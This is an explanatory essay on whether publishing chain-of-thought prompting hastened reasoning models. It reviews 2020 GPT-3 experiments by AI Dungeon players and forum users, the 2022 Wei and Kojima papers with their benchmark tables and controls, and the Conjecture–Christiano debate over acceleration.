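# Did publishing chain-of-thought prompting speed up the arrival of reasoning models?

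## What chain-of-thought prompting is, and the dispute over its publication

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The user either asks for the steps or includes a few worked examples in the request. Large models solve many arithmetic and logic problems far more often this way, with no change to the model itself. Players of a text game discovered the technique in July 2020, and researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo tested and named it in two 2022 papers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to produce long chains of such steps by itself. Other laboratories followed with their own, and developers call these systems reasoning models.

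The order of these events suggests that the 2022 papers led to the reasoning models. Some people who work on AI safety argue that publishing the method sped up a technology that is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Others answer that anyone who wanted a language model to do mathematics would have tried the same thing, and that the papers barely changed when reasoning models arrived.

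### Language models and how developers train them

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text a person supplies at the start is the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, call a prompt few-shot if it contains a few solved examples of the task and zero-shot if it contains none.

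Developers build these systems in stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the model vast amounts of data so that it picks up general knowledge (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Given a question, it continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which may not be a careful answer.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The developers give the model a problem, have it make many attempts, score each one, and adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. They repeat this over many problems. The score is called the reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward is given for each correct step. A verifier does the scoring, and it can be either a second model or a simple program that compares the answer with a known one.

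A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Longer chains use more test-time compute, the computation a model does when it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that the model's accuracy rose steadily with more test-time compute.

### One word problem, answered two ways

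*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens with the now-standard example. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have?

The Google team gave a model the apple question twice. Both prompts began with the same solved example, about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In one prompt, the example's solution was only the number 11. The model followed that pattern and answered only 27, which is wrong. The other prompt differed only in that the example's solution included the working: five balls at the start, two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven. With this prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

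One pair of answers, which the team chose to make the point, proves little. The stronger evidence comes from tests on whole problem sets, usually GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Kojima and colleagues found that even the worked example was unnecessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%.

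"Chain of thought" means the steps a model writes out, and "chain-of-thought prompting" means using the wording of a request, or examples in it, to get the model to write them. The word "thought" is a metaphor. Wei and colleagues said they chose it because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process, and researchers still argue about how closely the text matches the computation inside the model.

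### Why written steps help

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a neural network that runs its input through the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this was at least part of why models that could write working programs could not reliably add long numbers.

When a model writes something before it answers, each extra token adds another pass through the layers. The tokens also stay in the text, where later passes can use them as working memory. Nye and colleagues called the space for this writing a scratchpad. In their example, 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and only then writes 86. The carried 1 is now an exact digit in the text, whereas inside the network it would have been a pattern of activity that could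 be slightly off, with the error growing at every later step. Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, and models with one did better the larger they were.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute, by an amount that depends on how many tokens it may write. According to a survey of the theory, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results limit transformers without intermediate tokens to a narrow class of problems, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. With unlimited intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. These theorems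 concern what some transformer could do in principle, not how well GPT-3 will do on arithmetic word problems.

The working-memory account has limited direct experimental support. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested one small model on two artificial tasks and found that the tokens store intermediate values. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that strings of meaningless dots worked as well as written steps on certain tasks, so some of the benefit can come from the extra passes through the model alone.

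A different explanation concerns errors. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, a long-running page about the technique, treats a multi-step problem as a pipeline in which one mistake spoils everything after it. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and the problem has n steps, then the chance of a correct answer is

$$p^n.$$

For five steps at 90% each, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. At 99% each, it is about 95%. So if writing out the steps makes a model modestly more accurate on each one, its accuracy on the whole problem rises sharply. The formula also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that small models gained nothing from the method. At 60% per step, a model gets all five steps right only about 8% of the time, even if it writes them out.

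This is a toy model, as Gwern says. It assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the language model never recovers from a mistake. The last assumption fails for reasoning models. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its own mistakes.

Writing out steps helps language models a great deal, but they didn't do it from the start. Gwern's guess is that people seldom show their working in the kind of text that models learn to imitate, so a model goes straight to the answer unless the prompt steers it elsewhere. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, could already write out steps when asked, and the dispute is largely about how hard it was to think of asking.

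### The main dates

The table runs from the earliest known use to the present. The last line draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes reasoning systems as having become mainstream since January 2025. Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* covers what the companies disclose.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Early GPT-3 users and players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, get the model through arithmetic by having a fictional character work step by step (Gwern) |
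| December 2021 | Nye and colleagues publish the scratchpad paper |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and name the method chain-of-thought prompting |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues get the steps with one added sentence and no examples |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases an early version of o1 |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its reasoning model R1 together with the training method |
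| 2026 | Reasoning models are mainstream, and one from OpenAI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in May; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not show their models' raw chains of thought (Quanta Magazine) |

### The two views

The acceleration view is that publishing chain-of-thought prompting made reasoning models arrive meaningfully earlier. The AI safety company Conjecture argued for it in the post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. On its account, only a small circle around AI Dungeon knew of the technique for a few years, which held progress back. Once publication made it widely known, laboratories began training models to produce chains of thought, and the models became significantly more capable. Conjecture added that early gains compound, because a more impressive model attracts money that pays for the next one.

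The 2022 results add another argument for this side, beyond Conjecture's. Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count measures a model's size. Smaller models wrote fluent nonsense and often did worse than when they answered directly, so a researcher who tried the method on an ordinary model in 2021 would have had good reason to drop it. Researchers needed access to very large models, and the patience to test across sizes, to establish that the method worked and would work better with scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites both 2022 papers at the start, which shows that DeepSeek's researchers knew the work but not that they needed it.

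The easy-discovery view is that people would have found and used the technique almost as soon without the papers. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had earlier worked at OpenAI, made the strongest case for it in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote that the technique appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before training GPT-3. In his view, the technique failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it did not yet work very well. Both obstacles were going away whether or not anyone wrote a paper. The scratchpad paper strengthens his case, since Nye and colleagues, also mostly at Google, were already asking models to work "step by step" a month before Wei and colleagues published. His claim about OpenAI's internal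 discussions is the weakest part of the argument, because it rests on his word and his post cites no document.

The two sides could agree on every date in the table and still disagree about what would have happened without publication. Much of the dispute depends on what held the technique back between July 2020 and January 2022. If the models of 2020 already did much better when they wrote out their reasoning steps, and hardly anyone knew, publication ended a real delay, but if the gains were small until better models arrived, publication had little delay to end.

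### What a paper can supply

People who argue over whether the 2022 papers mattered often have different contributions in mind. A paper can introduce an idea, show with measurements that it works, draw attention to it, and train people. The papers could have been redundant for one of these and decisive for another.

Archived posts are the most direct evidence about the idea itself. A dated post from 2020 is enough to show that the idea existed before the papers did, but not that anyone in a position to build a reasoning model had read it. Evidence for that has to come from people who were inside the laboratories, who are recalling conversations years later and may have a stake in who gets the credit.

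A post showing GPT-3 working through one multiplication is much weaker evidence than scores on a dozen benchmarks. The controlled tests show what the 2022 papers were the first to establish, and later research shows who built on those findings. The tests also give some idea of how hard the evidence was to get. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their GPT-3 experiments through OpenAI's commercial service in April and May 2022 and had a paper out in May, so the work took weeks once someone had thought of the test. But outsiders couldn't run the experiments on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

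The evidence on attention is how soon other groups took up written steps after each disclosure, and whether they did so faster than the field's growth would explain. This evidence is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because PaLM itself appeared in the spring of 2022, between the two papers, and a better model leads people to try things whatever they have been reading. The easy-discovery view is also most vulnerable on attention. Christiano himself expected most of the acceleration from sharing information about models to come through increased interest and investment, and little to come from better research ideas.

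The training that researchers gained from the work is the hardest contribution to trace. Jason Wei, the first author of the January 2022 paper, later moved to OpenAI and worked on o1, as Willison (2024) mentioned in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* on the day of its release. This links the paper to the first reasoning model, but Wei would have learned just as much from the experiments if Google had kept them private. Publication let everyone else see who had done them, and the only evidence of how much that mattered comes from careers and insiders' accounts.

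Replications help answer a narrower question, which is how far others can get when they know a result is possible but not how it was achieved. OpenAI published o1's scores but withheld its raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek published R1 four months later.

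## Archived posts: what GPT-3 users found in 2020

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action or a line of speech and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton created the game, and more than a million people had played it by February 2020. At that time it ran on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which Walton had fine-tuned (trained a little further) on choose-your-own-adventure stories.

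OpenAI announced the much larger GPT-3 in May 2020 and let selected outsiders use it through a test version of its commercial service. In July, after several weeks of work with OpenAI, Walton's company added a setting called Dragon, which ran on a version of GPT-3. Dragon was for subscribers, but newcomers could try it free for a week. This let people without access from OpenAI use the largest language model of the day, though only within a story.

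### The 4chan threads

In July 2020, some users of the video-games board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, tried arithmetic with GPT-3 and shared their results in threads. GPT-3 got most multiplications wrong when they asked for the answer directly, as OpenAI's paper on the model had reported. According to Gwern, they could get correct answers by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on Gwern's website, includes one thread with Holo, a wise wolf from an anime series, and another with Lilly, from the romance game *Katawa Shoujo*.

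The format of the game probably helped. Players could only put questions to characters in the story, and a character who explains a sum to a friend works through the steps aloud. A model that continues the scene writes out those steps before it reaches the answer. Players didn't need to know anything about transformers to get this effect.

Alex Reisner reported on the threads in The Atlantic in April 2026, in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a short digest of the article, the players asked a character to solve a math problem and "explain it step by step", which is very close to the sentence Kojima and colleagues tested two years later. One anonymous poster theorized that because the model is based on human language, you have to talk to it like a person to get a sensible answer.

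Reisner's article has a slant. He is a staff writer who founded The Atlantic's AI Watchdog project and has also published a piece titled "Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster". He uses the 4chan story to support his larger argument that "reasoning" is a marketing word for imitating worked solutions. His headline claims too much, because the players prompted a model and did not train one. His date for the discovery, July 2020, is more reliable, because Gwern, who calls the same behaviour a remarkable capability of GPT-3, gives the same date.

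### Twitter and Hacker News

The earliest exact date in Gwern's directory is 17 July 2020, when a Twitter user called kleptid posted two results. In the second, kleptid had taught GPT-3 to run a brute-force "for loop", in which it went through candidate answers one after another and checked them. This goes a little beyond showing one's working, because the model can continue after a wrong guess.

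Other people tried variations. One Twitter user said their experiment was inspired by an AI Dungeon example in which someone discussed math in simple language. Another worked on parity, which is whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and invented a notation that made GPT-3 evaluate the digits pair by pair. The user reported that GPT-3 almost got the answer right.

On the technology forum Hacker News, a user named blixt recommended having GPT-3 add an "internal monolog" in parentheses before each answer. The posted examples are not very impressive. Asked about the best kind of pizza, the model wrote in parentheses that pizza comes in many kinds and it's hard to say which is best, then gave nearly the same sentence as its answer. Asked about Amsterdam, it mentioned the canals and the flower market in the parentheses and again in the answer. blixt claimed that the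 monologue made accurate answers more likely, but the examples can't show this because they include no answers without a monologue for comparison.

These posts show that several people were getting GPT-3 to write intermediate text by the summer of 2020. They are weaker evidence that each person thought of it alone. The person who tweeted about the AI Dungeon example was openly copying, and kleptid may have seen the 4chan threads. blixt's version looks more independent because it has no character, story or arithmetic.

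### Robertson's recursive sum

The most carefully documented experiment of that summer is Zach Robertson's. He described it in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT-3 Directly*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. "Amplification" was already Paul Christiano's term in AI safety research for making a model more capable by splitting a question into parts and having copies of the model answer them. Robertson wrote that the idea was unoriginal and that his was the first implementation he was aware of. He linked the game sessions and a notebook, and marked which words were his own.

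His task was to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means solving a problem by way of a smaller version of the same problem. The sum of a list is its first item plus the sum of whatever is left. For a list of 7, 4 and 9, that gives

$$\text{sum}(7, 4, 9) = 7 + \text{sum}(4, 9).$$

In the first half of the experiment, Robertson asked GPT-3 how to sum a list recursively and told it that the answer involved two steps. The model explained the first step badly but recovered after he prompted it further. He then went into the second step in more detail. The model sometimes went on to write his next question, so he had decided beforehand to cut off its text at the end of each answer.

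In the second half he had the model carry out the steps in two separate sessions, in different browser tabs. One session only returned the first item of a list, while the other kept a running total. With the list above, the first session would return 7, the second would add 7 to its total, and Robertson would then give the first session the remaining numbers, 4 and 9.

The session that returned the first item worked very well, better than asking for it inside the long conversation from the first half. The adding session made mistakes at first. GPT-3 could manage small sums but struggled with large ones, and when Robertson tried to teach it to carry, it "almost learned to carry and then over-fit", meaning it followed his examples too closely. Robertson re-rolled twice in his full run, each time discarding a reply that didn't answer the question and having the model write another.

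Robertson knew the procedure in advance, told GPT-3 how many steps there were, decided how to divide the work, moved the numbers from tab to tab and judged which replies were non-answers. GPT-3 described the steps with help, picked out first items and did small additions. This isn't quite chain-of-thought prompting, because Robertson stepped in between the steps. The 4chan dialogues were closer to it. Robertson's contribution was to say publicly that dividing a problem into steps increased what GPT-3 could do, and to suggest ways to develop the idea, such as prompting the model to break up its own questions and generate its own examples.

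In the replies to the post, one reader described pasting Robertson's opening question into Dragon and getting back two vague steps, the first of which was to count the items, followed by advice to call a function named recursive_sum. The reader had also tried to reproduce other people's GPT-3 results and got nothing nearly as impressive. Someone answered that the reader had probably given up too quickly, since the model can be taught over several turns. Elsewhere in the thread someone, apparently Robertson, admits that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that he almost quit several times. Yet according to the post, anyone patient with an hour to spare could probably reproduce the results.

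Lara Translate dates Robertson's post to September 2020, but Gwern's directory suggests late July. Its links run from newest to oldest, and their order places the post just after kleptid's tweets of 17 July and before blixt's comment. The directory also lists a second 2020 piece by Robertson, *GPT-3: Imitation Learning That Imitates Learning*, at a later position. September may be the date of that piece, though this is a guess. Robertson is unlikely to settle the question, since according to Lara Translate he remembers little about the discovery. The date matters because Christiano claims there were several discoveries within two months of GPT-3's release, and only the July date fits that claim.

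### How far to trust the transcripts

Walton warned against using his game to test GPT-3. On 2 August, he explained on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020) that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, to stop people from using the game to get access to OpenAI's service. His company had also fine-tuned Dragon on its own data and chosen settings that suited a game.

This probably explains why one reader failed to reproduce Robertson's result. The reader started a new custom game, pasted in the question and judged the first reply, which GPT-2 had written, according to Walton. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, made the same kind of mistake when they collected questions that AI Dungeon got wrong. Douglas Summers-Stay put those questions to GPT-3 directly, and it solved half of them. The game made GPT-3 look worse than it was, which must have put off some people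 who tried the trick once.

The players' habits pushed the other way. AI Dungeon has a button for rejecting a reply and getting another, and people generally posted the conversations that went well. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and a player presses the button until the answer is right, up to five attempts in all. The chance that the player ends up with a correct transcript is

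$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

A reader who sees only the transcript would think the model far more reliable than it is. A player can also help without pressing anything, by correcting the character partway through or by phrasing the next question so that it gives away the answer. In 2020, a commenter on Robertson's post predicted that people would share the examples in which it was hardest to see how much of the work the human had done, but added that only a little of that seemed to be going on in Robertson's case.

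Users sometimes posted failures too. Another LessWrong user tested the game's model on algebra, using the redo button when a reply was wrong or incoherent. The model still answered that x is 4 in 2x + 6 = 10 (it is 2) and that the square root of 120 is about 10.71 (it is about 10.95). It gave these answers without showing any steps. When the user asked why it was so bad at this, its reply gave training on romance novels as the reason. Someone else tried to teach a character to balance parentheses for a reward of $1,000. The character counted six letters in "apple", and the game narrated that he was right and had been paid. Characters in a story can succeed because it suits the plot, so the game's narration is not reliable evidence that an answer is correct.

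Even a few successes, however, can show that a model has an ability. On 17 July, the day of kleptid's tweets, Gwern (2020) reminded users on Twitter that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." If GPT-3 writes out a correct long multiplication even once without help, it has some ability that direct questions miss, because it is very unlikely to guess a four- or five-digit number by luck. The posts are therefore good evidence that written steps could work on GPT-3, but almost no evidence of how often they worked.

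Few of the archived posts give numbers. One exception, in Gwern's directory, is a 2020 prompt for Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its title mentions "agent clarification" and a score of 69%. OpenAI's paper had reported that GPT-3 did worse than chance on that test. The title doesn't separate the effect of the clarifying exchange from the effect of better wording in general. Later papers supplied that kind of comparison.

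People around EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, tested models of different sizes on math problems. Larger models were much better at solving the problems in several steps, while accuracy in a single step rose more gradually. One of the experimenters explained this with the same reasoning as Gwern's toy model, in which a small gain on each step becomes a large one over a long solution.

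This finding is a long way from an anonymous screenshot. It anticipates the result on model size that made Wei and colleagues' paper matter, and Gwern lists EleutherAI among the rediscoverers before any academic group. But it isn't evidence from the summer of 2020. The experimenters were discussing it publicly in late 2021, more than a year after the 4chan threads and only shortly before the first academic papers on prompting for steps.

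### Who knew about it

Conjecture claims that only a small circle knew of the technique, which seems to conflict with Gwern's account that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. Both can be true if the enthusiasts were a small circle, so the disagreement depends on how many of them there were and who they were.

There are a few signs that these posts reached readers. Gwern's tweet about sampling had 99,870 views, judging by the activity figures published with it, and about 3.6% of them led to a click or some other response. An ordinary tweet about plot summaries eight days earlier had 48,881 views and a response rate of 0.8%. In the same month, *gpt 3 etc* (2020), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, linked to screenshots of AI Dungeon conversations and a sample prompt for readers to try. On a page about GPT-3, Gwern advised people to recast a hard problem as a series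 of steps, such as a dialogue, and at least one other user copied the advice into a set of notes, *Misc. GPT-3 Information*.

These posts are mostly evidence of interest in GPT-3, and much weaker evidence of interest in written steps. Gwern's popular tweet was about wording and settings and doesn't mention working through a problem. The conversation that Marginal Revolution recommended was about what it is like to be an AI. Only the advice copied into the notes describes the technique itself, and one user's notes are weak evidence that it was widely known.

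The million players don't add much evidence either. Few of them could have seen the trick work, because Dragon cost money after the trial week and the free version ran on GPT-2, then on a smaller version of GPT-3. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models gained nothing from written steps. A free player who copied the Holo conversation would probably have got nonsense and moved on.

Gwern's own history is also evidence that the technique didn't have a very wide audience. In it, EleutherAI and then several academic groups "rediscovered" the technique, which they would have had little reason to do if everyone working with GPT-3 had known about it by August 2020. Conjecture is therefore closer to the truth about researchers in general. But the same history weakens Conjecture's conclusion, because several groups found the technique without help from a paper, which suggests that its discovery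 didn't depend on one.

The archived posts reveal least about the laboratories. The posts from that July come from players, hobbyists and forum regulars, and none of those described here includes a reply from anyone at OpenAI or Google. OpenAI had worked with Walton's company on Dragon for weeks, including on comparisons between versions of the model, so its staff had a reason to look at what players were doing. Whether they had already thought of having the model write out its steps is a question for the insiders' accounts.

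## The two 2022 papers and their experiments

In January 2022 Wei and colleagues published the first version of a paper that measured how often chain-of-thought prompting worked and whether the written steps were what made it work. The people who posted GPT-3 transcripts in 2020 couldn't answer either question.

### Eight worked examples

The team wrote eight short word problems, about trees in a grove, cars in a parking lot, lollipops and so on, and solved each in a few sentences. They put all eight in front of every test question. The comparison prompt contained the same eight problems with only the final answers, which was the usual few-shot method at the time. They reused these examples on four of their five sets of arithmetic problems and reported that they hadn't tuned the wording. (The fifth set, AQuA, is multiple choice and got four examples of its own.)

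The model always took the most probable next token, so each question got one answer and the team could not resample for a better one. The team also ran whole problem sets. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, enough that chance moves a score by only about a percentage point.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested five families of models. Google's were LaMDA, with up to 137 billion parameters; PaLM, with up to 540 billion; and the smaller UL2. OpenAI's were GPT-3 and Codex, a model for writing computer code. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

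| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
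| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

PaLM's 57% would be a poor score today, but it was a record in the spring of 2022. OpenAI researchers had set the previous record, 55%, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the set's more than 7,000 training problems and adding a verifier to choose among its solutions. Fine-tuning without the verifier gave 33%. With only eight examples in its prompt, PaLM slightly beat the version with the verifier, though it was three times the size of GPT-3. GPT-3, given the same eight examples, beat the version that was only fine-tuned but not the one with the verifier.

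The gain from chain-of-thought prompting depended on how many steps a problem needed. On problems that take a single operation, GPT-3 scored 90.9% without it and 88.8% with it. On MultiArith, a set of 600 problems that take several operations each, the prompting raised its score from 33.8% to 91.7%. A typical MultiArith problem is to add 42 red apples to 7 green ones and take away the 9 that students ate.

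Results outside arithmetic were more mixed. PaLM's accuracy at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions such as where to go if you want to be among people, PaLM barely improved and GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. Most of those questions can be answered with a single association, so there are few steps to write out.

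The team also made up two puzzles. One was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With answer-only examples, PaLM solved 7.6% of two-word names and failed on longer ones. With steps in the examples, it solved almost all the two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, although every example it was given had two words. Wei and colleagues called these toy tasks because the examples spell out the whole method and the model only has to repeat it on new letters.

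### What the controls ruled out

The higher scores might not have come from the steps themselves, since worked examples also make the prompt longer and add equations and mathematical language. To test these explanations, the team tried three other prompts on LaMDA and PaLM. The figures here are for the largest LaMDA, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K with answer-only examples and 14.3% with steps.

One prompt had the model write only an equation before its answer. If the benefit came from writing out the arithmetic, this prompt should have captured most of it, but it scored 5.4%. In one example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. When it worked in sentences, it found that the player scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total. Equations did nearly as well as sentences on easier problem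 sets, where the equation can be read directly from the question. On ASDiv, for example, equations scored 45.9% and sentences 46.6%.

Another prompt replaced the steps with a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation. The dots gave the model extra passes through its layers but no content. The model scored 6.4%, the same as with no steps, so the extra passes weren't enough by themselves. But an equation is much shorter than a solution in sentences, so the dots gave the model less extra computation than a real chain of thought would have, which weakens the control. The result doesn't conflict with the later finding, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, that dots can help on certain tasks.

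The last control kept the full reasoning but moved it after the answer. If the worked examples helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, the order shouldn't have mattered. The score was 6.1%, and on the last-letter puzzle it was zero, compared with 77.5% when the steps came first. The model evidently uses the steps it has already written to produce the answer.

The team also tested whether the result depended on how they had worded the steps. Two other authors wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with them, a little better than with the originals. It scored between 12% and 13% with solutions by the crowd workers who had written GSM8K's training answers and had no background in machine learning. All of these scores are roughly double the score without steps.

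For grade-school arithmetic, then, almost any sensible worked solution would do, which fits the easy-discovery view. Other tasks took more skill in writing the prompt. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the model scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50% for guessing. Two co-authors tried their best but could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that worked perfectly. Someone who tried the technique only once, on a task like this, could easily have concluded that it was useless.

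### How large a model had to be

Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, and repeated this threshold in their summary for Google Research, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*. Their results don't support a threshold that high. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score on GSM8K, and even the 8-billion version went from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith. The results better support a statement in the paper's appendix that the prompting made most models below 10 billion parameters worse. Above that size, the point at which it starts to help depends on the model family and the difficulty of the problems.

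The GPT-3 figures are a poor guide to the effect of size because the largest model also differed from the smaller ones in its training. OpenAI had trained all of them further to follow instructions. According to Kojima and colleagues, who used the same models, OpenAI fine-tuned the largest, text-davinci-002, on data up to June 2021 and the others on data up to October 2019. Some of the rise from 2.4% to 46.9% may come from the newer training. LaMDA gives a cleaner comparison because the team used only its base models.

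To see how a larger model improved the results, the authors read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In 20 the model had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter model converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8. The larger model fixed many errors of both kinds. The authors describe this analysis as preliminary, and 45 solutions is a small sample.

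The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that had reached the right answer. All but one or two were sound (the main text and the appendix give different numbers). Of 50 that had reached a wrong answer, 46% needed only a small repair, such as fixing an arithmetic error or adding one missing step. The rest had more serious errors, usually from misreading the problem.

### What the January version contained

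According to the version history in the paper's appendix, the first version, released in January 2022, had results only for LaMDA, so it didn't include the record score. Wei and colleagues added PaLM in the second version, GPT-3 in the third, and Codex and UL2 in the fifth.

Going by the final version's figures for LaMDA, the best GSM8K result a reader could have seen in January was therefore about 14%, when the record was 55%. The January paper showed that writing out steps could double a poor score, on a model that nobody outside Google could use. It also showed that accuracy rose with size when the model wrote out steps and hardly rose when it didn't, which was a reason to expect better results from a larger model. PaLM, which was larger, then scored 58.1% according to the revised abstract, or 56.9% according to the final version. A post on Google's developer forum, *Chain of thought reasoning*,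 quotes the revised abstract and lists the paper beside a link to the keynote of Google's 2022 developer conference.

This makes it harder to date the paper's influence from January, since part of what impressed people was PaLM. Without the earlier experiments on LaMDA, though, Google's researchers might have tested PaLM on word problems with answer-only prompts and reported about 18% accuracy.

### "Let's think step by step"

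In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues asked whether the worked examples were needed. Their work was not independent of the January paper, from which they took the eight examples and both puzzles. One of the team worked at Google, and they thanked Jason Wei and his co-author Denny Zhou for help with running PaLM.

Their method prompts the model twice. In their example, the question is how many punches Joe throws in a fight of five three-minute rounds if he throws 25 punches a minute. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model works out that he throws 75 punches a round and 375 in all. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the model's response, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes it with 375, and a short program picks out the first number.

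The second prompt sets the form of the answer, since there are no examples to show it. In the January paper, every worked example ended with "The answer is" and a number, and the model copied the pattern.

Most of their tests used text-davinci-002. The table gives its scores in percent.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
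| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On MultiArith, the added sentence took the model from about 106 correct answers out of 600 to about 472, or 79%. It helped far more than eight solved problems without their working. On GSM8K, it came within about eight points of the January method, and it raised PaLM's score from 12.5% to 43.0% with no examples. Worked examples on the wrong subject did much worse, and the model scored 27.0% on MultiArith when Kojima and colleagues gave it worked examples from a commonsense quiz.

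Some of the gains in the paper depend on how the comparison was set up. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence appears to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance, so something was wrong with the baseline. With a plainer request for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The same change made almost no difference on MultiArith and GSM8K, so those results are much more reliable.

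Accuracy on commonsense questions generally did not improve. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model sensibly discussed exercise, diet and sleep, but then chose three of the five options when only "exercise" counted as correct. In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right answer, kept going and changed it to a wrong one.

### How much the wording mattered

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 sentences, including "Let's think step by step", on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. The table lists some of them, with scores in percent.

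| Sentence added after the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| (no sentence) | 17.7 |

The irrelevant sentences are a control, showing that extra text in the prompt does nothing by itself and that the model has to start on a solution. These tests were run in August, after the paper had first appeared. The top score is slightly inflated because the best sentence was chosen by testing several on the same problems, but the next few scores are nearly as high.

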